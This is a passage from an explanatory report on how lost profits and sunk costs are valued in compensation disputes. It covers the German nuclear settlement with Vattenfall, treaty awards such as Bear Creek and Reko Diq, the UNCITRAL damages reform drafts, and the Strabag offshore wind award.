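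The objection is strong, but PreussenElektra did not have all the bargaining power. It needed extra volumes to keep its reactors running until their closing dates, so it would have lost money without a deal. It also owned half of Krümmel and could expect to get some of the purchase price back as a shareholder. Half of €27.83 is almost exactly the €13.92 it agreed to pay in 2021. The contract does not explain that figure, but the match suggests PreussenElektra may have regarded €13.92 as the true cost of the earlier deal.

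PreussenElektra was meanwhile suing Vattenfall and Krümmel's operating company for its half of the volume, 44,123 GWh, free of charge or, failing that, at €8.16. The 2021 contract gave PreussenElektra the economic use of its half free of charge. Krümmel's operating company also had to repay, without interest, what PreussenElektra had paid for earlier transfers, so the €27.83 price no longer stood.

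Irrek, a professor of energy management, tried to estimate the loss without access to the companies' internal figures. He averaged German power prices from August 2011 to May 2021 together with futures prices up to the end of 2022, which gave €43.11 per megawatt-hour. For costs, he used Brokdorf's published accounts for 2011 to 2016, which showed spending of €27.52 per megawatt-hour. The difference is a lost cash surplus of €15.59 per megawatt-hour before tax.

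He also calculated a contribution margin, the revenue left after subtracting only the costs that vary with output. Accounts do not clearly separate these costs from others, so he gave a range. The margin was €24.47 after subtracting fuel and similar supplies, and €13.73 after subtracting all material costs, including money set aside for nuclear waste and dismantling.

These prices would have given RWE very different sums for its 25,900 GWh:

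| Source of the price | Per MWh | RWE would receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PreussenElektra's fallback demand in court | €8.16 | €211m |
| PreussenElektra's purchase in 2021 | €13.92 | €361m |
| Irrek, lost cash surplus | €15.59 | €404m |
| Irrek, contribution margin | €13.73 to €24.47 | €356m to €634m |
| Sale agreed in 2019 | €27.83 | €721m |
| Settlement | €33.22 | €860m |

If the price had been €15.59 and PreussenElektra had still bought its 13,000 GWh, the state would have paid a total of about €977 million for the volumes instead of €2,286 million.

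The official price needs explaining and may be too high. If electricity sold for Irrek's €43.11, a margin of €33.22 leaves less than €10 for costs, which is less than Brokdorf spent on fuel and supplies in his sample. This is odder because the government claimed to have deducted full costs, which should give a lower margin than deducting fuel alone.

Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of years. Irrek left out Brokdorf's later accounts because the plant bought less fuel as its closure approached. The official price covers 2019 to 2022, when PreussenElektra's reactors were all nearing closure, so an extra megawatt-hour may well have cost less to generate. Germany also taxed nuclear fuel from 2011 to 2016 but refunded the utilities after the constitutional court struck the tax down in 2017. If Brokdorf's accounts for those years include the tax, Irrek's cost figures are too high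 and his estimate of the loss is too low.

Other choices he made favoured the utilities. He left out €8.61 per megawatt-hour of net interest costs in Brokdorf's accounts, and including them would have cut the lost cash surplus to €6.98. He called his work a rough estimate and used simple averages without discounting. Even so, he was right that an outsider could not reproduce the government's figure, because the government had not published its calculation when he wrote in May 2021. In *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes (18. AtGÄndG)*, Zdebel (2021), a member of parliament for the Left party, raised the auditor's opinion with the economics minister that same month.

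The two estimates also measure different things. The government priced an extra megawatt-hour in a competitor's reactor during its last years, while Irrek priced an average one in normal operation since 2011. The government's estimate suits a claim about unequal treatment, but Irrek's is closer to what Vattenfall lost. Irrek pointed out that the court had criticised the conditions and the cap in the 2018 law but had not demanded any particular price, so a lower figure might also have been constitutional, a question he left to lawyers.

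### Interest and tax

Vattenfall lost the use of its volumes in 2011 and received payment ten years later. Under the contract, the agreed sums settle any claim to interest for that period. The government said the price took interest into account. Vattenfall asked the ministry to correct this, because the calculation included no interest since 2011 and the companies had merely accepted a price without it. The company argued that the sum could have been considerably higher with interest.

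Adding ten years of interest to the €33.22 margin, which at 4 per cent a year compounded would raise it to about €49, would overstate the loss. The €33.22 is already the margin on electricity sold between 2019 and 2022, and a reactor that sold power in 2021 would not have had the money since 2011. For electricity that Krümmel would have generated in 2013, eight years of interest would be reasonable, but the valuer should then start from the 2013 margin instead of the later one.

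As with wasted investments, the companies pay tax on the compensation, so the valuer should use the margin before tax. At Irrek's assumed tax rate of 30 per cent, the owner keeps €23.25 of the €33.22. The valuer should compare that with the owner's after-tax loss of €10.91.

The settlement also left the companies with the risk that a reactor would generate less electricity than the parties expected, since the contract excludes further payments in that case. Because the sums were fixed, the companies' compensation did not increase when German wholesale power prices rose steeply from the second half of 2021. A company with working reactors could profit from that rise on any output it had not sold in advance.

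### Why the government settled

The German government gave several reasons for negotiating instead of writing another compensation law on its own. It expected the companies to challenge any law they had not agreed to, which would have left the constitutional violation in doubt for years. The joint ownership of Krümmel and Brunsbüttel was a particular problem because Vattenfall, PreussenElektra and the government disagreed about who legally owned the volumes. The government also admitted that it was unclear what a constitutional rule should look like. The contract leaves that question open and assigns each company its share.

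Letting individual reactors run longer would have cost the budget less, but the government wanted to end nuclear power as early as possible, so the talks were mainly about money. According to the bill's estimate of administrative costs, the parties met three times, for about five hours each time.

The government also wanted to end the claim Vattenfall had brought in 2012 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in the energy sector. The press reported the claim as about €4.7 billion before interest. Vattenfall reported in *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out* that it would receive €1,425 million from the state and €181 million from E.ON, a total of €1,606 million, or about a third of the reported claim.

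The fraction would be a poor rule of thumb. Germany argued that European Union law barred such arbitration between a member state and an investor from another member state, and the companies disagreed. A claim that might fail on jurisdiction is worth less than its face value in a negotiation, even if the valuation is sound. Under the contract, Vattenfall had to ask the tribunal to discontinue the case, each side paid its own legal costs, and they split the tribunal's costs equally. The tribunal never valued the lost electricity, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted €33.22, Vattenfall's much larger figure, or neither.

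### When a unit price is really a profit forecast

The €33.22 is a margin, so the settlement amounts to a lost-profits calculation with a fixed quantity. The court had refused in its 2016 judgment to protect mere prospects of profit, but the utilities still received something close to profits on the 2002 volumes because they had been legally entitled to produce that amount.

The forecast behind the price was unusually easy, though, because more than two of its four years had passed when the parties signed, and traders were already quoting power prices for the rest. An allowance covering thirty years of output would need a thirty-year forecast of prices and costs, so the fixed quantity would do little to make the total reliable.

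A market price can replace the forecast when several buyers have the capacity to use the allowance and the seller is free to keep it. Emission allowances in the European Union nearly meet these conditions, because many companies trade them and a buyer needs to know nothing about the seller's plant. An owner who loses such an allowance can buy another at the market price, so that price is a good measure of the loss.

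The German production volumes never had a market like that. They were useful only to someone with a licensed reactor, and the number of reactors was shrinking. By 2019 the price in a sale mostly reflected the bargaining strength of two companies that were also partners in the plant and opponents in court. A valuer can still check a forecast against such a sale, but should first ask whether the buyer had rivals and what the seller would have received by refusing.

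### The example project

The example project's licence allows 10 million units of output in total, and the state stops the plant before it produces any. A €10 change in the unit price therefore changes the compensation by €100 million.

The accounts allow a rough estimate of the price. The owner expects €150 million a year for ten years, or €1,500 million in total. If the plant would use the whole licence in that time, this comes to €150 per unit. Finishing construction will cost another €200 million, or €20 per unit, which leaves €130. Discounting for delay and risk would reduce it further.

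| Price per unit | Compensation | What the price corresponds to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €30 | €300m | Same total as the sunk costs |
| €50 | €500m | A low offer from another producer |
| €100 | €1,000m | A possible margin after discounting |
| €130 | €1,300m | All expected cash, less the cost of finishing, undiscounted |

The €130 unit price is the owner's profit forecast divided by 10 million, so an owner who could not prove the forecast cannot prove the unit price either. The licence caps the quantity but does not establish what each unit is worth.

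The state might argue that the plant could have produced only 8 million units in its remaining life. If that is correct and the owner cannot transfer the rest, each €10 change in the price per unit changes the total by only €80 million. The German cases suggest that the remaining 2 million units could also count if the licence is transferable, because another plant might have used them.

A partial sale works as it did at Krümmel. Suppose the owner has 10 million unused units, the agreed price is €100 per unit, and another producer will buy 2 million units at €50 each. The buyer pays €100 million, and the state adds another €100 million to bring those units up to the agreed price. The state also pays €800 million for the remaining 8 million units. The owner receives €1,000 million in all, of which the state pays €900 million.

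## Choosing between repaid costs and discounted cash flows before a tribunal

Vattenfall and Germany settled before the treaty tribunal had to value the lost electricity. A tribunal that reaches that stage usually has to choose between repaying what the investor spent and estimating what the project would have earned. The choice can change the award by a factor of ten or more. One tribunal ordered Peru to pay $18.2 million for a silver project that the government had stopped before construction. Another ordered Pakistan to pay $4.087 billion, before interest, for a copper and gold project that was also unbuilt. The Pakistani project was much larger, but the awards also differed because the tribunal in the Peruvian case counted costs. On that basis, Pakistan would have owed something like $220 million.

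### What the law asks for

Full reparation, the principle from the Chorzów case, governs most treaty breaches. For lost profits, tribunals usually turn to Article 36 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which allows them only if the investor has established them. Bonnitcha, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Damages and ISDS Reform*, point out that these articles concern disputes between states and that tribunals apply them to investors by analogy. (ISDS is investor-state dispute settlement, the system of arbitration under investment treaties.)

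For a lawful expropriation, most treaties require fair market value instead. The two standards often produce the same amount. After a complete taking, the investor's loss is the price the project would have sold for minus its current value, which is usually zero. Only a few tribunals have also compensated investors for a rise in value after the taking, according to the *Draft guidelines on the calculation of damages and compensation* (2025) by the secretariat of the United Nations trade law commission (UNCITRAL).

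Neither standard specifies how to calculate compensation, so investors and states argue mostly about whether a forecast is good enough to count as evidence.

In its commentary on Article 36, the International Law Commission expects tribunals to award lost profits only when an income stream is certain enough to be a legally protected interest, for example because the investor had a contract or a long history of dealings. The Commission also warns that a discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation contains many speculative elements.

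Tribunals describe the required degree of proof in different words, such as "sufficient certainty" or "balance of probabilities". UNCITRAL treats "more likely than not" as the minimum. Some tribunals relax the standard for the amount once the investor has proved that it lost something. This is reasonable because no single figure for thirty years of profit is more likely than not to be exactly right. A tribunal that required such proof of the amount would have to award nothing, even for a project everyone expected to make money.

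### What tribunals look for in a forecast

UNCITRAL's draft guidelines would have tribunals accept a DCF only under certain conditions, which the secretariat took from the award in *Rusoro v. Venezuela*, a gold-mining case:

- a record of past financial performance
- reliable projections of future cash
- an established market for the investment
- enough information to calculate a meaningful cost of capital, the average return that lenders and shareholders require, which serves as the discount rate
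- a regulated market, presumably because stable rules make income easier to predict

Few halted projects would meet all of these conditions, and tribunals have not used them as a checklist. Wolters Kluwer's *Future Profits vs Cost*, an article on several arbitral awards, concludes that tribunals care more about whether a project could have made money than about whether it already had.

An operating record helps because it replaces assumed prices and costs with real ones, and it does not have to be long. In *Eiser v. Spain*, the investors owned three solar plants that had been running only since May 2012 when Spain changed the subsidy rules in 2013. Spain argued that compensation should be based on the cost of building and maintaining the plants. The tribunal allowed a DCF because it considered a power station a simple business whose demand can be modelled from available data, but it cut the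 forecast from the investors' 40 years to 25. An annulment committee struck down the award in 2020 because an arbitrator had not disclosed links with the investors' valuation experts, not because of the valuation method.

Binding sales contracts can make up for the lack of a track record because they fix the quantity, the price or both, but they do not show that the owner could have delivered. A company called P&ID signed a 20-year contract in 2010 to process gas for Nigeria, which never supplied the gas. P&ID had not bought the land or built the plant, and it said it had spent $40 million. The arbitrators still awarded it $6.6 billion before interest for the full 20 years, because they saw no evidence that it would have failed to perform. In 2023 the English High Court found that P&ID had obtained the award by fraud. The case arose under a contract and Nigerian law, not a treaty, but it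 shows the risk of assuming that a company that has not built its plant would have fulfilled its contract.

For a mine, the equivalent of a proven product is a deposit measured by drilling. In IISD's *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Clara López, a law lecturer at King's College London, cites an industry estimate that only about one in 10,000 mineral finds becomes a working mine. IISD, the International Institute for Sustainable Development, is a think tank that campaigns for changes to investment treaties. Drilling removes much of the uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether anyone can extract the ore at a profit and with the authorities' consent.

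Permits are difficult because the state that stopped the project often also issues them. If a missing permit always ruled out lost profits, a state could limit its liability by delaying its decision on the application. A tribunal therefore has to ask what an authority acting properly would have decided. It should treat a permit that the state wrongly refused as granted, but the investor still has to show that it would have obtained the others.

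Finance matters for a similar reason. An owner that has spent €20 million on a project that needs €2 billion has no profits to lose unless somebody would have lent it the rest. A loan agreement is also useful evidence of value, because the bank will have checked the forecast before risking its own money. Likewise, a business plan that the managers used to make decisions before the dispute is better evidence than one that the investor's lawyers commissioned afterwards.

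### Cases in which the forecast failed

Bear Creek, a Canadian company, obtained concessions for the Santa Ana silver deposit in Peru in 2007 and 2008. It explored the site and applied for a permit to mine, but Peru revoked the concessions in 2011. The company claimed $224.2 million, based on discounted cash flows. According to Wolters Kluwer, the tribunal was not convinced that the project could produce profits, or that a buyer would have paid a price based on projected cash flows. It awarded the company $18.2 million for its costs, about 8 per cent of the claim. López adds that the project lacked environmental and social licences and faced strong opposition from local communities.

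In *Bilcon v. Canada*, the investors planned a quarry and a marine terminal in Nova Scotia. The project failed an environmental assessment in 2007, and the tribunal found that Canada had treated the investors unfairly in the process. They claimed $443 million for 50 years of profits. The investors had lost the chance of a fair assessment, but they could not show with sufficient certainty that a fair assessment would have approved the project or that the quarry would have been profitable. The tribunal awarded $7 million for the lost opportunity.

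In principle, a lost chance is worth the probability of success multiplied by what success would have brought. On the investors' own valuation, $7 million corresponds to a chance of about 1.6 per cent. The tribunal instead based the sum on what the investors had spent before it became clear that they would not get approval. This avoided having to guess a probability, but the sum did not depend on how good the chance was, so an investor with the same spending and a 60 per cent chance would have received the same $7 million.

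In *Eco Oro v. Colombia*, the company held a gold concession in an area of high-altitude wetland where Colombia restricted mining. The tribunal found a breach of the minimum standard of treatment, a basic guarantee of fairness, but in July 2024 it awarded no damages. Eco Oro had asked for about $700 million, using sales of comparable assets to value its loss as though the whole project had been destroyed. According to UNCITRAL, the tribunal considered this method wrong because the breach concerned only the opportunity to apply for environmental licences. A claimant that values only a total loss takes a considerable risk, because a tribunal that finds a smaller loss may have no evidence of its size.

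The same mismatch had already arisen in *Pey Casado v. Chile*. The first tribunal found unfair treatment but calculated damages as if Chile had expropriated the investment, so an annulment committee struck out the damages. A new tribunal then held that the claimants had not proved any particular loss from the unfair treatment.

Odyssey Marine Exploration did better than Eco Oro. It claimed more than $2 billion after Mexico refused an environmental permit for its plan to dredge phosphate from the seabed. In September 2024, a tribunal awarded it about $37 million, based on its costs.

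### Reko Diq

Reko Diq is a copper and gold deposit in the Pakistani province of Balochistan. Tethyan Copper Company, a joint venture of the mining groups Barrick Gold and Antofagasta, explored it and applied for a mining lease, which the authorities refused in 2011. The company told Arab News that it had invested more than $220 million by the time of the refusal (*World Bank court orders Pakistan to pay $5.8 billion damages*, 2019). In 2017 a tribunal found that the refusal breached Pakistan's investment treaty with Australia.

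In July 2019 the tribunal awarded Tethyan $4.087 billion in damages, $1.753 billion in interest and $61.98 million in costs, a total of $5.9 billion, according to Debevoise & Plimpton (2019), the law firm that represented Tethyan. The damages alone were more than eighteen times the sum invested. *Australian investor wins big at ICSID* (2019), a note by the law firm Allens, reports that Tethyan had claimed $11.43 billion.

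Pakistan argued that miners do not value projects by discounted cash flow (DCF). The tribunal disagreed and pointed to professional bodies that take the method into account, such as the Canadian Institute of Mining, Metallurgy and Petroleum. According to IISD's *Tribunal finds Pakistan breached FET* (2019), the arbitrators saw no fundamental uncertainties that would make a DCF inappropriate, but they reduced the sum, partly because of the tax terms Pakistan would probably have offered.

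The critics' frequent complaint that the model ran for 56 years is probably their weakest. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a dollar due in year 56 is worth about half a cent today, and the first 25 years account for about 91 per cent of the value of a level income over the whole period. Even at 5 per cent, they account for about three-quarters. Cutting the model to 25 years would have lowered the award, but it would still have been enormous.

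The assumptions about the early years matter far more. López objects that Tethyan had no environmental approvals, land access or construction permits, and that the mine needed a 700-kilometre pipeline through a conflict-prone region. She says the tribunal assumed the company would overcome every obstacle and mineral prices would stay stable. At a 10 per cent discount rate, a five-year delay at the start reduces the value of all later income by 38 per cent, and the mine would earn nothing if the pipeline were never built.

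This award is hard to reconcile with *Bear Creek*. Both companies had explored a deposit, but neither project had an operating record or a full set of permits. Part of the explanation is that Pakistan's breach was refusing the lease, so the tribunal had to assume that Tethyan would have received one, but that does not account for the other approvals. The tribunals seem to have disagreed about how much uncertainty is too much, and neither Article 36 nor the usual list of conditions sets a threshold.

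Tethyan never collected the full sum. Its chairman was open to a negotiated settlement within days of the award, according to Dawn's *TCC open to negotiated settlement with Pakistan*, and the parties reached one in 2022. Antofagasta left the venture for a fraction of the award. Barrick and Pakistani interests now each own half the project. When López wrote her article, Barrick was still looking for money to begin construction.

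This is some evidence, as she argues, that the award was too high. But Antofagasta sold its position after a decade of litigation, to end a dispute with a government that could not easily pay, so we cannot infer from the price what a willing buyer would have paid in 2011. The long delay before construction is also ambiguous evidence, because the refusal of the lease caused much of it.

### How large the awards are

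Huge awards are rare, but they raise the average. Bonnitcha and colleagues compared two collections of treaty awards. The averages below leave out the three Yukos awards of 2014, in which a tribunal ordered Russia to pay an oil company's shareholders more than $50 billion.

| Period and unit | Median award | Average award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000–2009, dollars of the time | $16.7m | $67.1m |
| 2010–2019, dollars of the time | $32.9m | $246.1m |
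| 2000–2009, 2021 dollars | $21.3m | $178.1m |
| 2010–2019, 2021 dollars | $27.8m | $207.6m |

The average award more than tripled in dollars of the time, but rose by only about a sixth in 2021 dollars. The two figures come from different collections of cases, and the adjusted one also includes some contract cases and cases in which the investor proved a breach but no loss. Tribunals used DCF far more often over these two decades, but the adjusted figures make it look less certain that the method caused the rise in awards. The size of the projects in dispute may also have changed.

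In a study that Bonnitcha and colleagues cite, tribunals rejected discounted cash flow analysis as too uncertain or speculative in about a third of the disputes where it was the main method proposed. An investor with an unbuilt project probably faces worse odds, because tribunals are most cautious about businesses with little or no operating history.

### The case for discounting an unbuilt project's profits

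Buyers pay for the cash they expect an asset to produce. A company that wants a copper deposit does not ask what the previous owner spent on drilling, except perhaps to judge how thorough the drilling was. If the legal standard is the price a buyer would have paid, a method that ignores future cash does not seem to measure that price.

Limiting compensation to costs can also reward the state for taking only successful projects. Suppose ten companies each spend $200 million on exploration, nine find nothing, and one finds a deposit that a buyer would pay $3 billion for. If the state owes only costs, it can take the successful project for $200 million, sell it for $3 billion, and leave the nine failures with their owners. The state would in effect hold a free option to buy any successful discovery at cost, and every investor would know this before it started drilling.

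A tribunal that awards sunk costs to avoid speculation still assumes that the project was worth what its owner spent on it, which would be a coincidence.

### The case against it

A tribunal can rarely check the forecast behind a discounted cash flow valuation. The discount rate, the product's price and the starting date can each change the result by hundreds of millions, and competent experts can disagree in good faith on all three.

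The parties' experts may not be acting in good faith, or may at least be under pressure. López argues that a company deciding whether to invest has reason to use a cautiously high discount rate, because it will lose its own money if the forecast is too optimistic. In a single arbitration, it gains from a low rate and loses nothing if the forecast is wrong. This seems right, and the state's expert has the opposite incentive. If the tribunal settles on a figure between the two, each side does better by proposing a more extreme one. UNCITRAL suggests "blind" assessments as one remedy, in which the parties explain their methods and assumptions to the tribunal but withhold the final figure until later.

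López also objects that DCF pays investors for risks they never ran. Tethyan received billions without building a mine, and its owners were free to invest the construction money elsewhere. Whether the objection is fair depends on how the DCF is calculated. A proper DCF deducts the construction costs the owner saved. It also values a risky project at what it would sell for, which is less than its average payoff, as in Barnes's example of the risky $111. An owner who receives that price gets what it could have had by selling the project the day before the state stopped it, so it isn't being paid for running the risk.

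The objection is valid when the discounted cash flow model leaves out the project's risks. If an expert assumes that every permit will arrive on time and applies the discount rate of a working mine, the owner of an unfinished mine receives the value of a working one, minus the cost of building it.

López's most ambitious argument is that no expert could make a discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation reliable for an exploration project. She distinguishes risk, where past cases provide the probabilities, from what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where the situation is so unusual that nobody can calculate them. She places exploration projects in the second category and argues that treaties should ban DCF for them.

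Investors buy and sell exploration projects. As López herself describes, small companies specialise in finding deposits and sell them to larger ones. Her preferred measures are sunk costs and actual sales involving the investment, so she accepts a market price for an uncertain project if someone actually paid it. She objects when tribunals construct the price from a forecast. This objection is narrower and more convincing than the claim that uncertain projects have no calculable value. It gives tribunals a reason to look for sales before forecasting cash flows, as the tribunal did in *Windstream v. Canada*. The next section discusses this approach for Strabag's German wind projects.

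If there has been no sale, the best argument for awarding costs is that they are easier to prove than the project's value. A tribunal that awards $18.2 million on the basis of invoices may be quite wrong about what the project was worth, but it can be confident that the investor lost that much money. UNCITRAL notes that the investor must still show, with sufficient evidence, that it incurred the expenses itself and that they were linked to the investment and not manifestly unreasonable.

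### What the example project is worth

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the example project's ten yearly payments of €150 million are worth €838 million today. The €200 million the owner still has to spend is equivalent to €182 million today. The difference, €656 million, is the value of the project on the day the state stops it.

This calculation leaves out the €400 million already spent, because a buyer would not care about it. The owner cannot add it to the €656 million either, because of the rule against double recovery.

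If the state does not take the equipment, the owner can sell it for €100 million, and the valuer has to subtract that amount from the loss under either method.

| Method and assumptions | Value | Loss after selling the equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DCF at 10 per cent | €656m | €556m |
| DCF at 20 per cent | €357m | €257m |
| DCF at 30 per cent | €203m | €103m |
| DCF at 10 per cent, even chance of failure | €237m | €137m |
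| Costs | €400m | €300m |

How much an even chance of failure reduces the project's value depends on when the owner learns of the failure. Suppose the plant uses a new process, nobody will know whether it works until the owner has spent the last €200 million, and a failed plant is worth nothing. The owner then pays the €182 million for certain and has half a chance of receiving the €838 million, so the project is worth €419 million minus €182 million, or €237 million. If a test could reveal the failure before the last payment, the owner would stop and keep the money. The project would then be worth half of €656 million, or €328 million, which is €91 million more for the same chance of failure.

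DCF gives the larger figure in only one of the four cases. It equals the €400 million spent at a discount rate of about 18 per cent and is lower at any higher rate. At a 10 per cent discount rate, the DCF matches or exceeds the costs only if the chance of success is at least 69 per cent. If that chance is below 22 per cent, the project is worth nothing, because a sensible owner would not spend the remaining €200 million.

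When a project's prospects are doubtful, the parties may swap their usual arguments. The owner claims its costs and calls forecasts speculative, while the state insists on a DCF to show that the owner would have lost money anyway. Chorzów supports the state here, because full reparation should not leave the owner better off than if the project had gone ahead. UNCITRAL similarly notes that the costs of expensive early-stage projects can exceed their market value.

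Valuers can also count the same risk twice, and the state's expert might well present this as caution. Raising the discount rate from 10 to about 27 per cent lowers this project's value roughly as much as assuming an even chance of failure. An expert who uses a 20 per cent rate because the process is unproven, and then halves the income for the same reason, gets about €95 million.

A tribunal's willingness to accept a DCF here would depend on facts that are not in the accounts. The owner has a licence and half a plant but no operating record. If it also has long-term sales contracts, a bank committed to lending the last €200 million, and a process that works elsewhere, it has a decent argument for a DCF and for a discount rate nearer 10 per cent than 30. Without them, a tribunal could easily follow *Bear Creek* and award €300 million, which is between the owner's worst and best forecasts.

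### Proposals to restrict DCF

States have been negotiating changes to investment arbitration since 2017 in a working group of UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law. At first they left damages to individual treaties. In 2019, governments that had lost large cases, including Pakistan and Nigeria, pressed the group to address damages, and the secretariat later drafted a provision on the subject.

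UNCITRAL's *Remaining provisions on procedural and cross-cutting issues* (2026), a set of slides, contains the draft text as of June 2026. Under it, tribunals could award damages only on "satisfactory evidence" and not for anything "inherently speculative". They would add interest at a reasonable risk-free rate, which would matter in a long case. In Tethyan, interest came to 43 per cent of the damages.

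Two further sentences are in square brackets because states have not agreed on them. One would allow damages based on future cash flows only after a case-by-case inquiry into factors such as whether the investment had operated long enough to establish a record of profitability. The other would cap awards at the investor's total spending, adjusted for inflation.

The sentence about operating records would change less than it seems to, because a record would be only one factor among several. A tribunal could still award lost profits for an unbuilt mine if it found the other evidence strong enough. The spending cap is much more drastic and would have reduced Tethyan's $4.087 billion award to roughly $220 million plus inflation.

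The cap also leaves the owner to bear the loss on a bad project without receiving the gain on a good one, because it sets a maximum but no minimum. A state could still use a DCF to argue for less than the costs. Before inflation and the sale of the equipment, the example project's owner would get €400 million instead of €656 million at a 10 per cent discount rate, but only €357 million at 20 per cent.

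Experts discussed the draft in Santiago in November 2025. According to UNCITRAL's *Summary of the ninth intersessional meeting on investor-State dispute settlement (ISDS) reform* (2026), they generally agreed that DCF can be appropriate but is likely to produce speculative results for investments that have never operated. Some preferred "reasonable certainty" to "satisfactory evidence" as the test. Others wanted investors to pay more or all of the legal costs if the award fell below a set percentage of the claim. Bear Creek recovered 8 per cent of what it claimed and Bilcon less than 2 per cent, so such a rule could have made both reconsider the amounts they sought. It might also discourage honest investors whose projects are difficult to value.

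UNCITRAL's Working Group III postponed its discussion of damages in early 2026, according to IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* (2026). ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), an observer's account, reports that in July the full commission adopted eleven procedural provisions, on matters such as evidence and the allocation of costs, but not the provision on damages.

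If states eventually agree on the provision, it will go into a protocol that each of them can accept or refuse. CCSI's *Time, Form and Coalitions*, a commentary from an investment research centre at Columbia University, points out that a reform would not bind states that oppose it. Until both parties to a treaty accept a new rule, tribunals under that treaty will keep deciding case by case whether a forecast is good enough.

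## Using market prices for unfinished projects in the German offshore wind cases

A tribunal that distrusts profit forecasts can look instead at what buyers have paid for similar projects. One did so in December 2024, when it ordered Germany to pay €241 million plus interest to two subsidiaries of the Austrian construction group Strabag for offshore wind farms they never built. Two other bodies reached very different results on the same reform of German wind law. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court required the state to pay developers only for surveys it could reuse. In May 2026 a second treaty tribunal awarded the developer Mainstream nothing on a claim of €353 million.

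The three rulings concerned different companies' projects. Most of the gap between them seems to come from what each body thought the developers were entitled to and the date from which it counted the damage.

### From first come, first served to state tenders

Until 2017, a company that wanted to build a wind farm in Germany's exclusive economic zone, the sea beyond its territorial waters, chose a site and applied for a permit. The first applicant generally had priority. The site was free, but the developer had to survey the seabed and marine life. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 30 June 2020* (2020) put the developers' spending at several million euros per project, compared with more than a billion to build a wind farm.

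Nobody coordinated these applications with the power grid, and a wind farm without a cable to the shore earns nothing. In March 2015 the maritime agency announced that it would discontinue the approval procedures in zones 3 to 5, the areas farther from the coast, because projects there had no prospect of a grid connection soon.

The Offshore Wind Energy Act, in force since 1 January 2017, put the state in charge of choosing sites. The state explores a site and then invites companies to bid for it. The winner receives the exclusive right to seek planning approval there, payment for its electricity and a grid connection. The Act ended the pending applications and made existing permits useless, with a few exceptions:

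- Wind farms already in operation kept the old rules.
- Projects with a firm grid connection could go ahead if they would start operating by the end of 2020.
- Advanced projects in zones 1 and 2 could compete in transitional tenders, and their owners could also take over the winning bid in a later state tender.

None of the companies that went to the constitutional court met these conditions. One of them had a permit, and none had started construction.

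### Paying for surveys the state can reuse

The court held that the developers had lost no property. It reasoned that a permit only confirms that an installation complies with the rules protecting shipping, wildlife and other interests. It had already said the same of reactor licences and their safety rules in the nuclear case. The judges accepted the developers' point that companies regularly bought and sold offshore permits, but said that a market price does not make something property under the constitution. They distinguished offshore permits from mining permits, which the court has treated as property because they give the holder an exclusive right to acquire the minerals.

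The money the wind developers spent on surveys was not property either, because they owned nothing at sea. The nuclear utilities could claim for wasted retrofits because they owned the reactors.

That left the general protection of trust, which German law derives from personal freedom and the rule of law. It limits parliament's power to devalue steps that people have taken under an earlier law. The old procedure had required the developers to carry out surveys, and some to attend hearings. Parliament could end that procedure, but it could not burden the developers more than the purpose of the change required.

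The state now had to explore the same sites itself, so it could take over seabed data that developers had already collected and pay for it without spending more than it would have anyway. Refusing to pay was therefore harsher than necessary. The developers had to bear their other losses, including the lost chance to run a wind farm. The judges reasoned that permits had always been temporary, that a more coordinated system was foreseeable, and that the developers had spent little compared with the cost of construction.

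The state owes the necessary cost of planning and investigations that it would now have to carry out itself, provided it can still use the results. The court assumed that the results are still usable if a bidder wins the site by the end of 2030. For surveys of marine life, the state owes only a small share of the cost. Under the old rules, such a survey was no longer fully usable after five years, and the complainants had carried theirs out between 2009 and 2011, so most of the surveys' value would have been lost even without the new law.

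Suppose a developer spent €3 million on marine surveys, €2 million on seabed work and €1 million on lawyers and managers. If the state accepts a tenth of the survey costs and all the seabed costs, it pays €2.3 million of the €6 million.

This measure depends on what the state saves, so it is narrower than the compensation for frustrated investments in the nuclear case. It can also treat identical developers differently. If two companies have equally good seabed data and the state awards one company's site in 2029 and the other's in 2032, only the first company is sure of payment, although neither controls the timetable.

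The court gave parliament until 30 June 2021 to enact a compensation scheme and let it decide the details. STRABAG (2020) welcomed the order and said it strengthened the protection of legitimate expectations in Germany, but added that the order did not immediately affect the group's earnings guidance.

### The Strabag award

Strabag and its two subsidiaries had already started an arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty in 2019. The database of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, lists a claim of €505.3 million and an award of €240.9 million. The tribunal found that Germany had treated the investors unfairly and indirectly expropriated them by destroying the value of their investment without formally taking it. Maria Chiara Malaguti, the arbitrator appointed by Germany, dissented in part.

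The result differs so much from the constitutional court's partly because the court reviewed only the 2017 Act. By then the complainants' projects had little prospect of a grid connection, so the Act destroyed less value than it would have a few years earlier. The arbitration covered a longer series of changes. NERA, the consultancy that valued the projects for the claimants, dates these changes from 2012 and counts central planning of grid connections and tenders for grid capacity among them. According to IISD's *First ICSID award against Germany*, the tribunal found a "creeping" expropriation, one that builds up over several measures.

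Suppose a project was worth €100 million in 2011, €10 million in 2016 after several changes to the rules, and nothing in 2017. A judge who reviews only the last law would find a loss of €10 million, while a tribunal that holds the state responsible for all the changes would find a loss of €100 million.

The interest on the award suggests that the tribunal used an early valuation date. Some reports give the award as €334 million because they include accrued interest. DK Havenergi's *Failed offshore wind projects in the North Sea trigger lawsuits* (2025), citing Der Spiegel, divides this into almost €241 million in compensation and about €92.5 million in interest. At 3 per cent a year, that much interest takes nearly 13 years to accrue without compounding, or 11 years with it. If interest ran from the valuation date, as it usually does, the tribunal valued the projects as of a date between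 early 2012 and the end of 2013.

The subsidiaries said they had invested about €122 million, so the award before interest was roughly twice their costs. NERA reports that the tribunal accepted its comparable-transactions method and awarded damages broadly consistent with its assessment. But NERA worked for the winning side, which gives it a reason to describe the outcome that way, and the award before interest was less than half the listed claim of €505.3 million. If that claim included interest, it should be compared with the award including interest, €334 million, which is about two-thirds of the claim.

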